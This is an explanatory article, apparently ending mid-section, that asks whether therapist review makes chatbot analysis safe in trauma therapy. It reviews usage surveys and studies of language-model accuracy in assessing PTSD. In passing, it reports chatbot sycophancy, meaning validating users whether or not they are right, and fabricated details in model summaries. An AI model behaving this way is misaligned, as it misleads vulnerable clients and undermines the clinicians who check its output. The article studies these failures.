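# Clinician oversight of chatbot analysis in trauma therapy

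## What is chatbot analysis in trauma therapy, and how often does the therapist see it?

Chatbot analysis is text in which a large language model, the AI system behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, interprets a person's symptoms, history, memories or relationships. People in therapy for trauma ask for it on their own, between appointments or in place of them. Some therapists also describe a client to a chatbot and ask for a treatment plan or a formulation, which is a clinician's working explanation of how a client's problems arose and what keeps them going. People often say this is all safe as long as a licensed therapist looks at the result. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of trauma treatment, what a language model does with a person's story, and how much of its output reaches a therapist.

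### PTSD, complex PTSD and their treatment

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow an extremely threatening or horrific event, such as an assault, a serious accident or combat. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, defines it by three groups of symptoms. The person relives the event as if it were happening now, in flashbacks, intrusive memories or nightmares. They avoid thoughts, people and places that remind them of it. They also keep feeling under threat, with constant watchfulness or a strong startle reaction. The American manual, the DSM-5, has a broader list of 20 symptoms, including guilt and lasting changes in belief, such as "nobody can be trusted". Clinicians often track these symptoms with the PCL-5, a questionnaire on which the client rates each one from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 80.

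Complex PTSD is a separate diagnosis in the ICD-11 but not in the DSM-5. A client with complex PTSD has all the features of PTSD and also lasting problems with emotion, self-image and relationships. It often follows years of inescapable trauma, such as childhood abuse, but the diagnosis depends on the symptoms, not the kind of event. Several of the added problems also occur in depression and borderline personality disorder, so a written description of someone who feels worthless and cannot keep relationships going will fit more than one diagnosis. Clinicians distinguish between them by interviewing the client, taking a history and observing the client over time.

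In most trauma-focused treatments, the client confronts the memory. In prolonged exposure, the client repeatedly recounts the trauma aloud, listens to recordings of the account at home, and gradually approaches avoided but safe reminders with the therapist's guidance. The rationale is that avoidance maintains fear, because someone who never drives past the crash site never finds out that they can. Cognitive processing therapy addresses beliefs that resulted from the trauma. A client who thinks "it was my fault" writes the belief down and examines the evidence for it, while the therapist asks questions and tries not to supply the answer. In EMDR (eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing), the client recalls the event while following side-to-side stimulation, usually the therapist's moving hand, and reports what comes up. For complex PTSD, some clinicians first teach skills for managing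 emotion, though specialists dispute whether clients need this. All of these treatments cause temporary distress, and the therapist sets the pace partly by what they see in the room, such as the client going blank or breathing unevenly.

### How a language model turns an account into an interpretation

Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, call language models "enormous statistical language prediction machines". The software splits the user's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. The probabilities come from training on a huge body of text. Further training, much of it on human ratings of replies, makes the output more useful and more agreeable.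 This further training is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user whether or not the user is right.

A client might type that she freezes when her partner raises his voice, and that her father drank. Sentences like these often appear near passages about childhood trauma and hypervigilance in the training text, so the model is likely to reply in those terms. That reading may be good, but the model had only her words and general patterns to work from, without her partner's account, her medical record or a view of her face. The reply may fill a gap with a likely detail she never gave, which is fabrication, often called hallucination. The reply also depends on how she words her question, since "is my partner a narcissist?" makes some replies far more probable than "why do we keep arguing?" does. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy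 (BACP) quoted Richard Miller, a counselling supervisor and AI ethicist, as saying that users may not mind whether an observation is accurate or only sounds accurate.

Older mental health chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa began as decision trees. People wrote the messages beforehand and the software chose among them, so a clinician could in principle read everything the chatbot might say. Newer purpose-built products use language models. The best known in research is Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College trained on cognitive behavioural techniques. Bernaerts and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Therabot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but not PTSD, in which users' symptoms fell over four weeks of use and a four-week follow-up.

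A general-purpose chatbot is one that nobody built or approved to deliver mental health care. Berliner Zeitung's *Depression* summarises a position paper in which the German psychiatric society DGPPN describes small to moderate effects for chatbots designed for therapy, but says these results can't simply be applied to ChatGPT. Yet in the Belgian samples that Bernaerts and colleagues surveyed, 96% of the students and 87% of the general public who sought mental health support from a chatbot had used ChatGPT. Only seven of the 276 members of the public named Replika, a companion app, and very few respondents named purpose-built products.

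### Three routes into treatment

The most familiar route starts with the client. Jolicoeur (2026), reporting for the Boston radio station WBUR, described Suzi Sanford of Fitchburg, Massachusetts, who asked Claude the day before a therapy appointment for an overview of her chats since the last one, so that she would remember what to bring up. Even a summary of weeks of private conversation is an interpretation, because it puts some worries first and leaves others out.

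Other clients bring much more than a list. Steve Siddals, a researcher who interviewed people about their use of chatbots for mental health, told BACP about a woman who asked ChatGPT what causes anxiety disorders. It recommended a book on toxic parents. After reading it, she concluded that her father had narcissistic personality disorder and her mother borderline personality disorder, and she spent up to five hours a day going over her past with the chatbot. She also used these chats to validate her decision to limit contact with her family. She found all of it healing. A therapist who met her then would have heard an already formed account of her childhood that had started with a chatbot's reply. Researchers have begun to study such encounters. *When Clients Bring ChatGPT to Therapy*, an interview study with ethics approval from Oxford University, sought psychodynamic therapists whose clients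 had brought AI interpretations into a session.

On the second route, the clinician enters the case material into the chatbot. *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* surveyed practitioners from January to March 2026, recruiting through professional associations and mailing lists and asking recipients to pass the invitation on. According to ICT&health's *Helft psychotherapeuten gebruikt algemene AI-chatbots*, a Dutch report on the results, 766 professionals in 30 countries took part and 54.6% used generative AI in their psychotherapy work. About 85% of those users relied on ChatGPT. Treatment planning was the most common clinical purpose, at 41.9% of users, or roughly 23% of all respondents. More than 30% of users turned to AI for reflective practice or clinical supervision. Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University, one of the researchers, said that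 people had always assumed paperwork would come first, and that the scale of use surprised her most.

Other polls suggest more modest use. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026), a survey of its members, found that 40% had not used AI in their practice, 20% used it for clinical notes and 12% used it for administration. A 2024 BACP survey put use among its members at 11.6%. However, psychiatrists do different work from psychotherapists, and the 2024 figure is old for this field. The 30-country survey probably overstates use, because people who use AI are more likely to answer and forward an invitation to a survey about it. It still shows that many therapists use a consumer chatbot for clinical judgement as well as for letters.

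Psychologists may use such tools without telling their clients, a practice that *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls "hidden AI". The paper infers that the practice is common but gives no count.

The third route is for therapist and client to agree on a tool for use between sessions. Grow Therapy (2026), a company that offers AI tools alongside therapy, points out that a client with a weekly appointment spends one hour in care and 167 outside it, and argues that AI use in those hours should involve the therapist. The company has a commercial interest in that argument. *It's Complicated AI Report 2025* (2025), from the Berlin-based therapy platform It's Complicated, found some demand for AI support between sessions, which 45.1% of 225 clients said they would welcome. The 80 therapists surveyed preferred AI behind the scenes, for research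 summaries, transcription and administration.

How much the therapist sees on this route depends on the arrangement. If the therapist reads every exchange, they are a human in the loop. If the software forwards only flagged messages or a weekly digest, the therapist is on the loop and doesn't see what the software leaves out.

### How many clients use chatbots, and who asked

Estimates of overall use vary considerably. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among those in severe distress, almost half had done so. In the German survey that Berliner Zeitung covered, 38% of 1,386 people with a diagnosis of depression had discussed their problems with an AI.

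Part of the spread comes from definitions. Researchers who analysed 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations classed 0.21% as mental health conversations under a definition that required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% under one that accepted any mental health content. Both percentages are shares of conversations, not people, so they do not contradict the surveys. epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a digest for clinicians, concludes that a patient who "talks to AI" may be doing anything from venting to disclosing a crisis.

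The main source on what therapists encounter is the Chatbots and Mental Health Survey, which the American Psychological Association (APA) ran online from 9 to 26 April 2026. The APA drew a random sample of US psychologists from state licensing lists and its own membership database, and 1,242 completed the survey. All held a doctorate and saw patients. The number invited was more than 22,000 according to the APA's news release, but more than 19,700 according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). The published completion rate of 6.3% fits the lower number. By either count, more than nine in ten of those invited did not respond. If psychologists with experiences of AI to report were more likely to respond, the results are biased despite the random sampling.

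Of those who did, 77% said their clients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that about 39% had talked with clients who used AI to diagnose themselves, 35% had clients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional, and 33% had clients who used one to assist with their treatment.

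These are percentages of psychologists, so a psychologist with 30 clients is included in the 39% even if only one of them diagnoses himself with ChatGPT. The figures show that most psychologists now encounter the practice, but not what share of clients engage in it.

According to Scientific American, the 36% figure for psychologists who reported clients becoming dependent on a chatbot applies only to those whose clients used AI for therapy or companionship. In the same subgroup, 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions, 68% said clients felt supported or validated, and 41% had clients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. These figures reflect the psychologists' impressions, with no measure of dependency and no comparison group.

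### What clients keep to themselves

A psychologist can report only the use that clients mention, and the evidence on what they leave out is thinner than one would like.

Bernaerts and colleagues found that among 73 Belgian students who used chatbots for mental health support, 42 were or had been in psychological treatment, and 35 of those 42 (83%) had not told their therapist about their chatbot use. The students were in an applied psychology programme and took part for course credit. Half of the 42 had already finished treatment, and some may have started using chatbots only afterwards, when they had no therapist to tell. More than two-thirds of all the student users rarely had such conversations. The 83% may therefore reflect students who thought a few short chats weren't worth mentioning as much as it reflects secrecy.

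A stronger sample provides less direct evidence. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 through a nationally representative panel maintained by RAND, a research institute. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 63.3% had told no one, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, a category that included parents, teachers and physicians. Most of these young people were not in therapy, but respondents who had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months were more likely to use chatbots for advice (27.7% had). They were no more likely to tell anyone about it, though this estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.43 to 2.35) and there could be a real difference in either direction.

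The survey closest to the question is *The Third in the Room: AI in Therapy Report 2026*, which It's Complicated published in November 2026. The respondents were 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists across Europe. It's Complicated recruited them through an open call for anonymous answers, which closed on 1 October, and tried to reach beyond its own users. The sample was therefore self-selected.

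*Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026), a commentary by a contributor to the report, gives contradictory figures for disclosure. According to the headline, six in ten clients have not told their therapist about their AI use, but according to the text, "only six in ten" have. The commentary gives no basis for choosing between these figures, so we can conclude only that between 40% and 60% of the clients who used AI had kept it from their therapist.

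Balick's other figures are consistent. About 96% of respondents used general-purpose chatbots, 47% of the clients who used AI found it easier to open up to a chatbot than to a therapist, and 72% of therapists had heard at least one client talk about using AI, up from 65% a year before. That rise is weak evidence of a real increase because the 2025 edition had only 80 therapists. A seven-point gap between groups of 80 and 300 could easily be chance, even if both had been random samples.

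The reasons clients stay silent are less clear. Sentio, an American organisation that trains therapists, says its research found that most clients do not mention their AI use unprompted, sometimes out of shame but more often because it does not occur to them that it matters. Its summary gives no figure. Therapists' discomfort may also play a part. Two of the people Siddals interviewed said their therapists seemed uncomfortable or confused when they heard about it. If Sentio is right about the usual reason, therapists would learn about much of this use by asking directly.

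The 2026 literature review *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that high chatbot use with low disclosure to clinicians is well documented, but that nobody has yet shown how nondisclosure affects diagnosis, adherence or the relationship between client and clinician. The first finding may not hold for trauma therapy, because these surveys sampled students, young people, psychologists or therapy clients in general, and people in treatment for PTSD may behave differently. They may disclose less, since shame and avoidance are part of the condition, but that is a guess.

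A client can also tell the therapist about using a chatbot without sharing its analysis, for example by mentioning in passing that ChatGPT has been helpful.

### The safeguard claim

Much of the advice calls for a professional to review the output. In the public guide it issued with the survey, the American Psychological Association recommends verifying any mental health information from AI with a health care practitioner. Clarke, in *Psychologists issue warning over AI chatbots giving 'harmful' mental health advice*, reported a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists in which 88% were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight.

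People are advised to check chatbot analysis with a professional, and some infer a stronger claim, that the analysis is safe to use in trauma therapy if a licensed therapist reviews it. "Safe" here means that errors in the analysis do not distort the diagnosis, the treatment or what the client believes about the trauma. The claim does not require the chatbot to be accurate, because the therapist is supposed to catch its errors.

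A client in prolonged exposure after a car crash might tell a chatbot that she goes blank during sessions, and the chatbot might reply that she is dissociating and that her treatment is harming her. If the reply is wrong, five things must be true for the therapist's review to protect her.

1. The therapist sees the output. Ideally this means the text itself and the question that prompted it, since her recollection of the reply may be milder or more alarming than the original.
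2. The therapist can check it. There has to be something to check it against, such as session notes, a PCL-5 score, published research or further questions to the client.
3. The therapist notices the error. The means to check are of no use if the reply reads well and the therapist lets it pass. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own evidence or judgement should overrule it, belongs here.
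4. The therapist can correct it in time. If she reads the reply on a Tuesday and cancels the rest of her treatment on the Wednesday, a good explanation at the following week's session comes too late.
5. The client accepts the correction. She has to find the therapist more convincing than a chatbot that has agreed with her for months.

If any one of the five conditions fails, the error can get through. How the conditions apply depends on the route. When the client brings the output, none of the five is guaranteed, and the disclosure surveys provide evidence only about the first. When the therapist enters the case material, the first is met automatically, but the error may become part of the therapist's own formulation, and the client, who may not know that a chatbot was involved, has no reason to question it. With an agreed tool, whether the first and fourth are met depends on what the product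 passes to the therapist and how soon.

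## How accurately can a language model assess a person from a trauma account?

The more often chatbot analysis is wrong, the more errors a reviewing therapist has to catch. Researchers have measured error rates mainly for the narrow task of scoring or diagnosing someone's symptoms. They give a language model an interview transcript, ask for a score, and compare it with a questionnaire, a structured diagnostic interview or expert ratings. The best models do this about as well as trained people, who aren't very good at it either. Clients and therapists often want a chatbot to explain why the person feels as they do, but none of these studies tested that.

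### Estimating PTSD severity from a short recording

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on transcripts of recordings from 1,437 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks of 2001. During a visit to a health programme, each participant sat in a private room and answered on-screen questions aloud about their life, family and the effects of 9/11. The recordings averaged seven and a half minutes, or about 700 words. Participants also filled in the PTSD Checklist (PCL), and the models estimated each person's total from the transcript. This was the older 17-item PCL, with totals from 17 to 85, although the paper sometimes calls it the PCL-5. Its points do not translate directly into PCL-5 points.

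GPT-5 was the strongest single model. Its estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.44 and were off by 7.9 points on average. Llama-3.1-70B, whose weights Meta publishes, had nearly the same correlation (0.43) but a larger average error of 11 points. A much smaller model trained specifically to predict PCL scores did almost as well as GPT-5, with a correlation of 0.42 and an average error of 8.0 points. Averaging the small model's estimates with GPT-5's gave the best correlation, 0.57, so each model's estimates contained information that the other's lacked.

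Some of the paper's figures for GPT-5 conflict. With three worked examples in the prompt, the correlation is 0.475 in one table and 0.438 in another, although the average error is 7.95 points in both. The second table also lists 0.475 as the correlation without examples after a statistical rescaling, so the first table may contain a number from the wrong column. The results without examples before rescaling (a correlation of 0.441 and an average error of 7.89) are consistent throughout the paper and are safer to cite. GPT-5 reached a correlation of 0.52 when the prompt defined the groups of PTSD symptoms.

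A correlation of 0.44 is weak evidence about any one client. Squaring it gives 0.19, so the estimates account for about a fifth of the variation in people's questionnaire scores. If scores followed a bell curve, GPT-5 would put two randomly chosen people in the right order of severity about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

An average error of 8 points means that a client with a questionnaire total of 40 would typically get an estimate near 32 or 48. Kaliosis and colleagues mention 44 as a common diagnostic threshold, so the same client could land on either side of it, and some estimates are off by much more than 8 points. An 8-point error is also less impressive than it looks, because most people in this population score between 17 and 30, so a guess near the average is rarely far off. For example, estimates from Llama-3.1-70B before Meta trained it to follow instructions hardly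 distinguished one participant from another, but after the researchers rescaled them to the known average and spread of the scores, their average error was only 9.4 points.

Human raters were no more accurate than the models. Two raters estimated the PCL score from 187 of the transcripts, and their estimates correlated with the questionnaire at 0.44, compared with 0.53 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.59 for GPT-5 on the same transcripts. The raters, whom the paper calls experts, were graduate students in clinical psychology working under a licensed psychologist. They had practised on 70 interviews, seeing the true score after each one. They agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.96) even though their estimates matched the participants' own reports only modestly, so agreement between two raters is weak evidence that either is right.

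GPT-5 therefore beat trained readers, but at a task therapists seldom face. A therapist can ask follow-up questions, or hand the client the questionnaire, which takes a few minutes and gives the actual score. GPT-5's estimates may still add information beyond that score. Among people with the same PCL score, those with higher estimates had higher mental health care costs at the time (a correlation of 0.28) and slightly more PTSD symptoms at their next visit (0.13). The sample was 93% male, with an average age of 58, and everyone had lived through the same disaster. Survivors of childhood abuse or a recent assault may talk about their trauma differently.

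Therapists also want to know whether a client is getting better, which the models assess less accurately. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, had 108 adults record a one-minute diary each day for two to three weeks and averaged the ratings of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The average correlation between these ratings and self-reports was 0.42 for differences between people, but 0.28 for day-to-day changes in the same person. The researchers measured broad traits such as negative emotion and detachment, but not PTSD.

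### How the prompt and the choice of model change the answer

Kaliosis and colleagues say that using a model with little context can reduce accuracy by up to 40%, but they do not show how they calculated this. The closest match in their results is that Llama-3.1-70B's average error in estimating total scores was 41% larger without background information. The error was 11.0 points, compared with 7.8 when the prompt included the information that most people score between 17 and 30 and that scores above 50 are rare.

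The correlation rose only slightly, from 0.443 to 0.452. The extra information corrected the general level of the scores, which the model had no basis for setting without it, but did little to help it distinguish badly affected people from mildly affected ones. Telling the model that the speakers were describing their lives after 9/11 helped slightly more with that distinction (a correlation of 0.470). A client who types her story into ChatGPT can describe her circumstances, but she doesn't know how people like her usually score.

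The choice of model may matter even more than the prompt. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, built 880 versions of a depression rater by combining 11 open models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules, then ran every version on the same 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. The versions split evenly on whether one participant, who reported only mild symptoms, screened positive for depression.

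Many of these versions ranked people reasonably well, which is the usual test of accuracy, but two versions that did so disagreed on an average of 40% of the participants. Two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked people almost equally well, but in their typical set-ups Qwen would flag 24 people in 100 and Mistral would flag 80. When Lin merely reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged shifted by a median of 21 percentage points.

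Lin halved the disagreement, to about 20%, by resetting each version's cut-off with the questionnaire scores of 40 people. A therapist with one client has no such group to calibrate on. The study covered only open models and only depression. Larger models ranked people better, but even the largest varied widely in how many people they flagged. The results may also matter for trauma work, because among people below the depression cut-off, the models were more likely to flag those with more PTSD symptoms as depressed. The two sets of symptoms overlapped so much in this sample that Lin could not tell whether the models were confusing them.

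A client who is unsure about one chatbot's answer might ask a second chatbot. If the two disagree, at least one is unreliable on this point, but agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than she may think.

### Detecting a PTSD diagnosis

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers with clinicians' diagnoses from a structured interview, a stronger reference than a questionnaire. The 555 participants talked about recent stressful experiences, how they had coped and who had supported them. Clinicians separately diagnosed 125 of them (22.5%) with PTSD. The most accurate model, GPT-4.1 Mini, was right for 81% of participants, only slightly more than the 77.5% that a program would get right by answering "no" every time.

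The researchers then searched the explanations that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote for the PTSD cases it had missed. These explanations often named symptoms but also mentioned coping, social support or preserved functioning. The search only counted keywords, and the researchers caution that the explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers. Still, the pattern suggests that the model could miss PTSD in a client who holds down a job, has a kind partner and mentions nightmares in passing.

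Earlier tests gave mixed results. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* (Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies, one of which used 1,295 mothers' accounts of childbirth. In that study, ChatGPT-3.5 identified only 20% of the women whose questionnaire scores indicated PTSD. A classifier trained on numerical representations of the accounts identified 85%, but it also raised more false alarms. The accounts therefore contained information about PTSD, most of which ChatGPT did not use when it answered directly.

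*Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews* (Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B performed better when the prompt included the DSM-5 symptom criteria. It then scored 0.66 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Across the methods tested, accuracy was higher for severe PTSD and for people who also had depression, and lower for the milder or less typical cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

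The clearest failure was in a study of children and adolescents, where two older language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, predicted symptom severity less accurately than a program that gave every child the average score. In *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives*, Giuliani, Sharp and colleagues (2025) collected spoken accounts from 400 participants in the United Kingdom and South Africa about a month after a traumatic event, most often a road accident or another accidental injury. They then trained the models on the transcripts.

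A short questionnaire about the memory itself, such as how vivid or jumbled it felt, worked far better in the British sample, where it explained 58% of the variation in symptoms, but it explained only 11% in the South African sample. Part of its advantage may come from children reporting both their memories and their symptoms on questionnaires. The researchers suggest that the models may have done poorly because children's language is still too variable, or because avoidance leads children to leave out the worst parts. Adults with PTSD also avoid, so their written accounts may have the same omissions. RoBERTa and XLNet are far smaller than current chatbots, so the result does not show that a newer model would fail on the same transcripts.

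The meta-analysis *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* pooled eight studies of depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicidality. It estimated that GPT-4 detects 83% of cases, but the 95% confidence interval, from 38% to 97%, is too wide to settle how accurate the model is. The newest models tested in the PTSD studies above are GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. Later models may be more accurate, since OpenAI's models improved from one generation to the next in the World Trade Center study.

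### Models compared with practising clinicians

It is fairer to judge a language model against clinicians than to expect perfect accuracy. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka et al., 2026) compared ten language models with 108 clinicians in German hospitals, most of them early in their careers. The study used three filmed interviews in which a trained simulated patient portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia. The clinicians watched the video, while the models received only a transcript. For each interview, they had to rate 100 possible symptoms as present, absent or not assessable. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct ratings.

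GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate models, with 72% of ratings correct. The clinicians averaged 68%, with individual scores from 36% to 89%. GPT-5.1 scored higher than the average clinician on all three interviews (81% against 79% for depression, 76% against 68% for mania, 60% against 58% for schizophrenia), but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The clinicians were more accurate collectively, as their most common rating for each symptom was correct 77% of the time.

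Clinicians and GPT-5.1 made different kinds of errors. The clinicians tended to give a definite rating when the interview provided no basis for one, which accounted for 44 of the 69 errors in their most common ratings. GPT-5.1 more often rated absent symptoms as not assessable, doing so for 28 symptoms, against three for the clinicians. The difference is less clear than the paper's summary implies, because GPT-5.1 also gave a definite rating to 33 symptoms that the experts had called not assessable.

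GPT-5.1 was cautious partly because it had no video. Rating nine of the symptoms, such as motor restlessness and blunted emotional expression, depends on watching the person. GPT-5.1 rated these as not assessable 63% of the time, and in the schizophrenia interview it got all nine wrong. A transcript of a trauma session would also leave out the visible signs a therapist uses to set the pace. The prompt restricted the model to evidence in the text and offered "not assessable" as an answer, which may also have encouraged caution. People rarely set such rules when they ask a chatbot about their own lives.

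The researchers also simulated using GPT-5.1 as a tiebreaker between two clinicians who had rated the same interview. The 2,091 pairs of clinicians disagreed on 35.5% of ratings. Choosing one of the two clinicians at random gave the correct rating in 41% to 46% of these disagreements. GPT-5.1's rating was correct in 69% of those about depression, 71% about mania and 52% about schizophrenia. A board-certified clinician's rating was correct in 63%, 68% and 59%, respectively.

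This is the most encouraging result for therapists and models working together, but the evidence is weak. The study used GPT-5.1 because it had done best on these same three interviews, which inflates its score. None of the interviews concerned PTSD, and only three board-certified clinicians had rated the one on schizophrenia. No clinician in the simulation saw the model's rating or decided whether to accept it, so the simulation did not test for automation bias.

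### Over-reading symptoms, and why base rates matter

In a study of psychosis risk, a different condition from PTSD, language models made errors that a trauma therapist would recognise. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 678 partial interview transcripts from 373 young people, 77.7% of whom were at clinical high risk of psychosis. The most accurate model, Llama-3.3-70B, flagged 93% of the cases that met the risk criteria (a sensitivity of 0.93), but it also wrongly flagged 42% of the cases that did not (a specificity of 0.58).

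Two experts read a random tenth of the model's written summaries. They judged 93.3% fully accurate and found that 2.7% contained fabrications that affected the score. Typically, the summary said that an experience had distressed the person or disrupted daily life when the person had not said so. The model had carried these ideas over from the scoring instructions in its prompt. The experts counted only fabrications that affected the score, so the total may be higher.

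The experts also examined the 15 cases where the model's scores differed most from the researchers' scores. In about half, the model had treated an unusual but normal experience as a symptom. One example was mistrust after a bad experience. Another was a participant's worry about bullies, which can produce a high suspiciousness score even though it makes sense for someone who has been bullied. Trauma clients frequently describe such reactions.

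These errors are the opposite of the missed PTSD cases that Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues found. The interview questions probably explain much of the difference. The psychosis interviews asked about strange experiences and the other interviews asked about coping and support, and in each case the model's errors leaned towards the subject of the questions. If that is right, a therapist cannot correct for chatbot error with a rule such as "it always exaggerates".

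The reliability of a positive result also depends on the condition's base rate, or how common it is among the people assessed. The table applies Llama-3.3-70B's sensitivity (93.4% before rounding) and specificity (58.0%) to two groups of 1,000 people.

| | 77.7% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 777 | 200 |
| Correct positive results | 726 | 187 |
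| False positive results | 94 | 336 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 89% | 36% |
| Chance that a negative result is right | 72% | 97% |

The model performs equally well in both columns, but the second group has many more people without the condition, and 42% of them get a false alarm. If 5% of the people had the condition, a positive result would be right about 10% of the time.

These figures come from research on psychosis risk and illustrate the arithmetic, not how well any chatbot detects PTSD. The 89% is itself calculated from the share of participants at high risk (77.7%), but the researchers scored visits, using only the symptoms that the partial transcripts covered. In their results, 79% of positives were correct, which implies that about 63% of visits met the criteria. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between groups. The comparison group here was healthy volunteers,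 and people with other psychiatric problems would be harder to tell apart from those at risk.

The right-hand column is probably closer to what happens in trauma therapy. A client in treatment for PTSD usually has that diagnosis already, so a chatbot adds a further label, such as a dissociative disorder, bipolar disorder or borderline personality disorder. Each of these is less common among such clients than PTSD. A study of Chinese hospital records, *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, found that GPT-4 and two other models were also less reliable on rarer diagnoses.

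### When the chatbot has to ask the questions

In all of these studies, the model received text only after people had finished talking. A client who confides in a chatbot has no interviewer, so the quality of the assessment depends on whether the chatbot asks about what she leaves out. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes the evidence on open-ended interviewing across a wide range of disorders as limited.

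In *MentalHospital* (2026), an early test using simulated psychiatric encounters, GPT-5.5 was by far the best of the five models compared. It covered 85% of the relevant content about the patient's main complaint but only 56% of the content on mental state, which includes mood, perception and thinking. In trauma work, the missed content could include whether the client loses track of time or feels unreal.

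A good interviewer also knows when to hold off on a diagnosis. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) introduces a test of whether models recognise incomplete evidence and either ask for more or decline to answer. The test's developers warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe.

### Scoring symptoms is different from explaining them

A PCL score measures how badly certain symptoms have troubled someone, not what caused them. The client from the previous section, whose father drank, freezes when her partner raises his voice. A chatbot may tell her that she freezes because her father's drinking taught her to expect danger, but she may be freezing because her partner is frightening. Her PCL score could be the same in both cases, so even if a model estimated it perfectly, the score would not show which explanation is right. If her partner is dangerous, a therapist who accepts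 the chatbot's explanation may help her to stay calm around him.

Researchers can test a score because they have something to compare it with, but they rarely have that for an explanation of someone's history. To test an explanation properly, they would need evidence from outside the account, such as records or other people's recollections, or a prediction that could turn out to be false. For example, if the belief "it was my fault" keeps a client's symptoms going, the symptoms should ease once she stops believing it. Therapists' own formulations are hard to test for the same reason, but a therapist can treat a formulation as tentative and revise it over months of sessions. None of the studies in this section validated a causal interpretation of a person's history, whether a model or a clinician produced it.

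The closest evidence comes from a check by Kaliosis and colleagues of the reasons Llama-3.1-70B gave for its PTSD scores. Three graduate students reviewed 359 claims from 50 transcripts. By majority vote, 95% of the claims were supported by what the participant had said, but 11% involved a wrong inference, or nearly one per transcript. When the students judged whether the model had rated severity too high or too low, they agreed little more than chance would predict, and the researchers dropped the question.

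The students checked whether a claim fitted the transcript and supported the score. A model could pass that check on every claim and still be wrong about the cause. For example, it may be accurate that a client's father drank and that she freezes when her partner shouts, but saying the first caused the second would still be a guess. A therapist can check some of the individual claims, but the causal link is much harder to verify.

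A chatbot's evidence is less direct when it assesses someone other than the user. The woman who came to believe, through ChatGPT and a book, that both her parents had personality disorders was relying on diagnoses of two people who had taken no part in the conversation. The models in the studies above worked from the assessed person's own words or, in the Chinese study, psychiatric records.

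## Does chatbot advice fit the way trauma treatment works?

A chatbot can describe a client's symptoms accurately and still give her advice that works against her treatment. For example, a client might start shaking in her kitchen while she types out her memory of a car crash. She is safe there, and most people would tell her so. In prolonged exposure, a therapist usually doesn't, because the client is supposed to find it out for herself.

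### How avoidance maintains PTSD and how exposure works against it

When the crash comes to mind, she turns on the television and feels better. The relief makes her likely to do it again, and she goes on believing that she would have fallen apart if she had kept remembering. Small precautions, which clinicians call safety behaviours, can have the same effect. If she drives only with her husband beside her, she may credit him for every safe arrival.

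There are two main accounts of why exposure helps. In the older one, fear fades as the person stays with what frightens them (habituation), and the network of fearful associations changes. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain that in the newer account, inhibitory learning, the old link between the reminder and danger survives, but the person learns a competing link between the reminder and safety. They learn it when what happens differs from what they predicted. For example, a client who expects to lose control has to stay with the memory long enough to see that she doesn't. Stopping early is a problem on both accounts, because on the first her distress has had no time to fall, and on the second she has not tested her prediction.

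Lenton-Brym and colleagues note that treatment guidelines recommend trauma-focused psychotherapy as the first choice for PTSD. One form is prolonged exposure, which includes imaginal exposure, where the client recounts the traumatic memory. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (BN, Mattioli and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist of what the therapist should do.

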